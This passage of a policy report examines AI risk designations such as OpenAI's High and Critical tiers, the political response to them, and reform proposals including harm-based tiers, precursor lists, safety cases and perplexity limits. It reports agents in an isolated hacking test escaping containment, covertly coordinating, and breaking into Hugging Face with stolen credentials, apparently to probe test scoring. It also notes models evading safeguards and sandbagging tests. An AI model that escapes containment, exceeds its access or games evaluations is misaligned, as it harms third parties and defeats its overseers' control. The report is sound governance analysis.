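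That one got more attention. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* covered it before the release, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced it on social media. Fortune (2026) described the cyber risks on release day. Five days later it reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said OpenAI didn't seem to have put in place the safeguards against a misbehaving model that its framework requires at the High cybersecurity level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

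The announcement on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical reached the trade press and general news sites as far away as India. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. But it also listed persuasion among the risks that OpenAI tracks, more than a year after OpenAI had dropped it, which suggests that even specialist reporters don't always keep up with what the tiers cover. When the formal designation came on 1 September, the headline of Fried (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, was about who could use the model. Two weeks later the Midas Project complained again. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group said that OpenAI had not published risk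 assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

Coverage did not obviously fall from one designation to the next, and the same watchdog filed legal complaints over two of the three. No public enforcement action seems to have followed either complaint by late November.

### What followed the break-in at Hugging Face

The summer's incidents drew a much stronger response. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, used it to get online, and then combined further flaws with stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

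The scale of the attack became clear on 26 August, when METR published an outside assessment. According to the summary in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. An unreleased internal model took part in 95% of the attack activity. OpenAI publishes designations mostly for models it releases or is about to release, so the public tiers could hardly have warned anyone about that model.

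| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Dozens of public interest groups and academics ask Congress to investigate |
| 4 August | Attorneys general from several states tell OpenAI that they intend to take decisive action |
| 22 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opens an investigation and sends 16 detailed questions |
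| By 10 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sends separate questions |

FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, cited the incident when they introduced a bill to require "kill switches" that could rapidly shut models down. Another Democrat, Lori Trahan, pressed for hearings after Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached outside systems three times.

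Hawley's letter went beyond the evidence in saying that OpenAI had known about the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue, because METR had not determined when OpenAI found out. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Blumenthal was asking about wider attempts to evade safeguards, including agents' use of public websites to coordinate.

Not every inquiry can be attributed to the break-in. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. The US government had also acted on capability alone. FedScoop mentions that the Trump administration used export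 controls to slow Anthropic's Mythos and Fable over security concerns, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber tier that could have prompted this.

### Fatigue or something else

If alarm fatigue explained the difference, the response to designations should have weakened with repetition. The three cases can't test this because each was a first: the first High of any kind, the first High in cybersecurity and the first Critical. Novelty could have kept attention up even if people were already ignoring routine designations. A fairer test would compare Astra with the later GPT-6.2 models, which were also Critical, or follow High in biology from one release to the next. The passing mention in OpenAI's own system card is weak evidence that the company had come to treat the biology label as routine, but it doesn't show how readers saw the label.

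The attack on Hugging Face also added to the coverage of Astra. Help Net Security and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) both reported OpenAI's assurance that Astra had played no part in the attack, which OpenAI would not otherwise have needed to give.

The law accounts for part of the gap. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A designation, by contrast, matters under the law mostly through the developer's own promises about what it will do at that level, and the Midas Project relied on such promises both times. The law does not explain why senators wrote about the break-in,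 since they can write to a company about any subject.

Visible harm is the more convincing explanation for what Congress did, and there is some direct evidence that it changes minds. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans rated scripts as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies said so. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script told the story of Hugging Face instead, and participants stopped dismissing the future risks as implausible.

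The firm was looking for messages that build support for regulation, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Most participants had not heard of the break-in before their session, which took place three to four weeks after OpenAI disclosed it. So the official reaction can't have been a response to widespread public alarm about the incident, at least among people like these.

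In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People may overstate how closely they follow the news, but the public doesn't seem to have tuned out the repeated warnings about AI. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. A later ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents' concern about hacking came from the break-ins, the Critical designation or the company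 leaders.

Harm also gives officials someone to blame, which a designation rarely does. A company that announces a Critical model is reporting on itself and describing its precautions, so a senator or an attorney general has little to accuse it of. The break-in had a victim, and officials could blame a company that had failed to contain its own test.

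## Proposals for finer, domain-specific and continuous designations

Few AI designations will be followed by an incident as visible as the break-in at Hugging Face, so a designation has to inform people and prompt protections without one. Reformers have proposed four changes to help designations do this: tiers based on estimated harm, a shared list of precursor abilities, a required safety argument, and a continuous score for general ability.

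### Tiers based on estimated harm

In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), the conclusions of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It proposes classifying AI systems by the harm they are expected to cause, not by ability alone. Risk managers would estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm and an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm might both be acceptable, while a 5% chance of the first and a 95% chance of the second might not be. The memo sketches four tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", but leaves the number of tiers to depend on society's tolerance for risk.

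Each tier would have responses set in advance. One option is a risk budget, where a company estimates how much each protection reduces the risk and what it costs, then chooses any combination that brings the system down to an acceptable tier. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe the protections, which Caputo and colleagues think might work better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk.

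The main attraction of estimating harm directly is a common unit. Nobody can add OpenAI's "High" to Microsoft's "high", but estimates of expected deaths or economic damage can be compared and, with care, added together. This matters because the public bears the combined risk from every company. An estimate of harm can also change while the model stays the same, for example by rising when someone discovers a new jailbreak.

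The difficulty is measuring risk. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars for some risks are unacceptably large, and for those risks they would use a set of representative scenarios instead of numbers. They consider cybersecurity promising for numbers because organisations already report attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones.

Expected deaths are much harder to estimate in biology. Suppose they equal the number of groups that try to make a weapon, times the chance that a model's help lets a group succeed, times the deaths from each success. Before the laboratory trial with novices, experts overestimated the AI group's success rate about fivefold. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 125 (5³). Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out, the product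 could typically be wrong by a factor of about 16. If tiers were set a factor of ten apart, a model would then often be placed in the wrong one.

Harm-based tiers would therefore separate models better in cybersecurity than in biology. Because protections can move a system into a lower tier, harm-based tiers could also give the same label to a weak model and a strong but well-protected one, as OpenAI's old post-mitigation scores could. Capability tiers preserve that distinction. Caputo and colleagues partly address this problem by noting that attackers can currently remove or get around protections, so an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever protections its developer adds.

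These tiers would be strong triggers because each has a planned response. But a developer could lower its tier by assuming fewer attackers, and outsiders would struggle to prove the assumption wrong. The memo suggests that governments supply some of the inputs, such as estimates of what malicious groups can do. It also favours independent auditors but warns that companies might capture them.

### A shared list of precursor abilities

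In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research proposes breaking each dangerous capability into the smaller abilities that a model needs first, instead of estimating harm. He calls these "precursory capabilities" and defines them as skills without which the dangerous action is impossible. They form a sequence from basic skills to ones close to catastrophe, and the later ones could serve as "penultimate redlines".

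Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would agree on one list of precursors for the whole industry. Each company would then identify the precursors it considers too risky without protection and commit to measures for when a model acquires them. Google DeepMind's tracked levels also require action before a model reaches a critical level, but the company writes them for its own models.

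Outsiders could check specific abilities more easily than they can check whether a model gives "meaningful" help. A list of precursor abilities would also separate models more finely than a single threshold. If models can acquire six precursors only in a fixed order, the list distinguishes seven positions. If they can acquire them in any order, it distinguishes up to 64 profiles (2⁶). Unlike a tier name, a profile would also show which abilities a model lacks.

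A list of necessary skills is much better at ruling a capability out than at ruling it in. A model that lacks one of the skills can't perform the dangerous task, but a model that has them all may still be unable to combine them. Biology tests already have this problem. Once leading models have every listed skill, the list would have a ceiling effect too. It would also fail to rule a capability out if a model found a way around a supposedly necessary skill.

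Pistillo treats feasibility as the main objection. Researchers may not understand AI abilities well enough to write the list of precursors, experts may never agree on it, and an ISO standard usually takes about three years. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold in three years, and the finished standard might describe precursors that every model had acquired long before.

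Pistillo proposes starting with the items on which experts already agree, through a faster body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and letting the standards bodies extend the list. As a precedent, he cites a server energy-efficiency standard that a small consortium developed before ISO adopted it. A partial list is better than none, but AI abilities change faster than methods of measuring a server's power use.

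A company would find it hard to dispute a precise item on the list, but it could still train a model to do badly on a published test, or decide that only the last precursor requires protection. Two companies could then agree on what their models can do and respond quite differently.

### A safety argument before each step

Pistillo's paper pairs the list with safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company would have to make a safety case at set milestones, at least before developing a model further, using it internally or releasing it. It could commit not to proceed until the case showed that the system was safe. If it had low confidence in the argument, it would have to strengthen its protections.

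According to Pistillo, capability thresholds already depend on an unstated safety argument. A company that releases a model because it falls below a threshold is arguing that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A safety case states that argument and its evidence, and it can also argue that controls would contain a model that has the capability. A safety case covers a particular setting, including the users and the systems the model can reach, whereas a level usually describes the model alone.

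Under a system of levels, a company that can neither rule a capability in nor rule it out has to decide what to call the model. If a safety case is required instead, the company has to keep working until its argument for the model's safety succeeds. Anthropic adopted a weaker form of this idea in its 2026 recommendations for the industry, and Google DeepMind requires a safety case at its critical levels.

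The weakness of safety cases is that there is no agreed way to judge whether the argument is good or just long. When Pistillo wrote in early 2025, no frontier company had published a safety case for an AI system, and he said the benefits depended on safety cases moving beyond sketches. The developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Much of the evidence also comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

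A safety case would prompt action more reliably than any of the other proposals, because a model couldn't be released until its safety case was approved. But approval would do little to distinguish released models, since all of them would have it. Readers would have to compare the arguments themselves, which companies may organise differently. Independent reviewers would make approval harder to game, and they could restore some of the lost distinctions by publishing how confident they were in each argument.

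### Perplexity, a continuous score

A continuous score has no top tier that can fill up with models. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by one such score, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the score, a tester takes text that the model did not see in training and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If there are N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, then

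log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ.

Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The table converts some reported scores, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

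| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing "groundbreaking" mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

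Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages mainly draw out what it has learned. Models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, and he expects perplexity to remain informative for longer. Perplexity would also reflect faster progress if AI systems began to discover better pretraining methods, which he thinks could happen as soon as 2027.

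He proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November OpenAI published a post by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, that supported the idea. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve, and requiring proof of sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity "alongside other evaluations", and models should pass the first only if people can still monitor them. They accepted that applying the standards would take some judgement.

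Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki's essay also did not specify what its milestone was, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters, cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

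Perplexity fixes one problem with the EU's compute threshold, which tracks ability less well as algorithms improve. Perplexity measures the result of training, so better algorithms improve the score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

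### What perplexity misses

According to the Greek news site Infocom, TechCrunch reported two limits that Pachocki acknowledges: the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Part of the first problem is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 200 (the sum of −ln p over all its tokens). If one model divides the text into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. That difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models, even though neither of the two models predicts the text better.

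Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. In the example, both models then score 0.29 bits per byte. Marin, an open project for building language models, publishes a method that does this and lets each model split the same documents in its own way. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, cautions that the texts must still be the same and prepared the same way, and that a score also depends on how much preceding text the model can use.

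Companies can compare their models when they cooperate. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base uses the same tokens as OpenAI's models, and Microsoft tested it on OpenAI's data with permission. According to thezvi, its score was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This is the best evidence so far that a shared score could work, but Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said the industry would need different test data and would probably need to measure in bits per byte.

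Checking the scores without a company's cooperation is much harder. OpenAI's test data is a fixed sample of its own private code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Outsiders also need the probabilities a model assigns to text they supply. The documentation for UK AISI's evaluation tool *Perplexity* lists only two ways of running models that currently provide these probabilities.

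Perplexity's incomplete coverage is a more serious problem than comparison. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same score, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. Over the same period, its leading models went from below High in biology to being treated as High. A threshold based only on pretraining perplexity would have missed this change.

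Perplexity also measures general ability rather than danger in one domain. OpenAI's figures show how well its models predict code, which is some evidence of their hacking ability but little evidence of whether they could help with biological weapons. A developer could remove sensitive biology texts from the training data and leave the score for code almost unchanged. Pachocki says perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

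A more accurate model can have a worse perplexity score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that greater confidence improves the score only if accuracy rises enough to justify it. Suppose model A's top guess is right 70% of the time, and it gives the correct token a probability of 50% when right and 30% when wrong. Model B's top guess is right 80% of the time, and it gives the correct token a probability of 90% when right but only 1% when wrong. Model B is more accurate, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 1.01 compared with 0.85 for model A. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar caution from Google DeepMind researchers.

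Equal changes in the score may not mean equal changes in ability. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove a third of the avoidable error if the floor for OpenAI's data were 0.50, but two-thirds if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger leaps in ability near the floor, which would make a limit set there very sensitive to measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is already a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

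A perplexity limit would also give companies a reason to want a worse score. A developer could stay on the permitted side by using less code in pretraining, choosing noisier test data or making up the lost ability through reasoning. Software companies can't do the same with exploit prediction scores, because attackers decide whether those predictions come true. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, not harmful events, so no record of outcomes can show that 0.70 is the right limit.

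Even so, the score distinguishes successive base models better than a tier that includes them all. It is probably most useful for deciding when to test. Developers could run a full set of dangerous-capability tests each time perplexity fell by an agreed amount, then choose protections based on the results in each domain. This would fit OpenAI's plan to use the score with other evaluations, provided developers also tested after improvements in reasoning.

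### How fine a tier can be

Adding tiers may not solve the ceiling effect, because tiers can't distinguish models more finely than the tests behind them. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

If a regulator set tier boundaries at 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, the interval would include parts of three tiers. If the interval covers 95% of the probability and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate is about 22 hours. The model then has a 25% chance of belonging in the 8–16 hour tier, 53% in the 16–32 hour tier and 19% in the 32–64 hour tier.

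Errors this large would create false differences between models. Two equally capable models, each measured separately with the same uncertainty, would get different labels about 62% of the time. This figure would be lower if both attempted the same tasks, because they would share part of the error. Widening each tier from one doubling to four (for example, from 8 to 128 hours) would cut the figure to about 19%, but the tiers would then distinguish very little.

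Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers that match the measurement error in each domain and grow larger in higher tiers. A cautious regulator would then classify Mythos Preview by the top of its interval, 55 hours, and put it in the 32–64 tier, although the best estimate is in the tier below. With boundaries at each doubling, a buffer that size would raise models by an average of about 1.3 tiers. The caution may be sensible, but outsiders would see higher labels even though the models had not become more capable.

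If a developer published the estimate and its uncertainty interval beside the tier, readers comparing two models could see that estimates of 20 hours and 30 hours might not reflect a real difference. The tier boundary would still affect which safeguards apply, and a company whose model fell just above it could fairly say that another round of testing might put the model below. Boundaries are easier to defend when they are far apart relative to the measurement error, or when duties phase in gradually across them.

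### Expiry dates and scheduled retesting

None of the four proposals requires a designation to expire. The terrorism alerts that replaced the colour code each had an end date, and an AI designation could have one too. Letting the safeguards lapse when the designation expires would be dangerous, because a model doesn't become harmless with time. A safer rule would keep them in place until the developer had tested the model again.

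Scheduled reviews would be most useful for precautionary designations. For example, a review six months after GPT-5's High designation in biology would have coincided with the publication of the novice trial in February 2026. The trial wouldn't have settled the matter, but OpenAI would have had to say whether its doubt remained and what evidence might resolve it. Readers could then tell whether the company had confirmed a designation or never revisited it.

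Findings that a model is below a threshold should expire as well. Caputo and colleagues would classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before pretraining and continuing through training. After release, they would reassess it when its abilities or the threats changed, since an old model can become more capable when better tools are built around it, or more dangerous when a skilled new group of attackers appears. To limit the amount of retesting, they suggest grouping similar older models and retesting a representative one, if research shows that such models respond to new techniques in the same way.

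A fixed schedule may be too slow on its own. At AISI's estimated rate for cyber tasks, the length of tasks leading models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, which is more than one tier in the doubling scheme. Scheduled reviews would therefore need to run alongside tests triggered by events such as a new jailbreak, a large training run or a sharp fall in perplexity. To avoid adding to alarm fatigue, companies could record routine renewals in a public register and announce only changes.

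A developer could still game the schedule by repeating an easy test until the designation was renewed or removed. An outside tester could prevent this by choosing the tests and publishing inconclusive results. Retesting also achieves little once a model's weights are public. If a later test put gpt-oss at High, OpenAI could do little more than warn people who defend against biological or cyber attacks.
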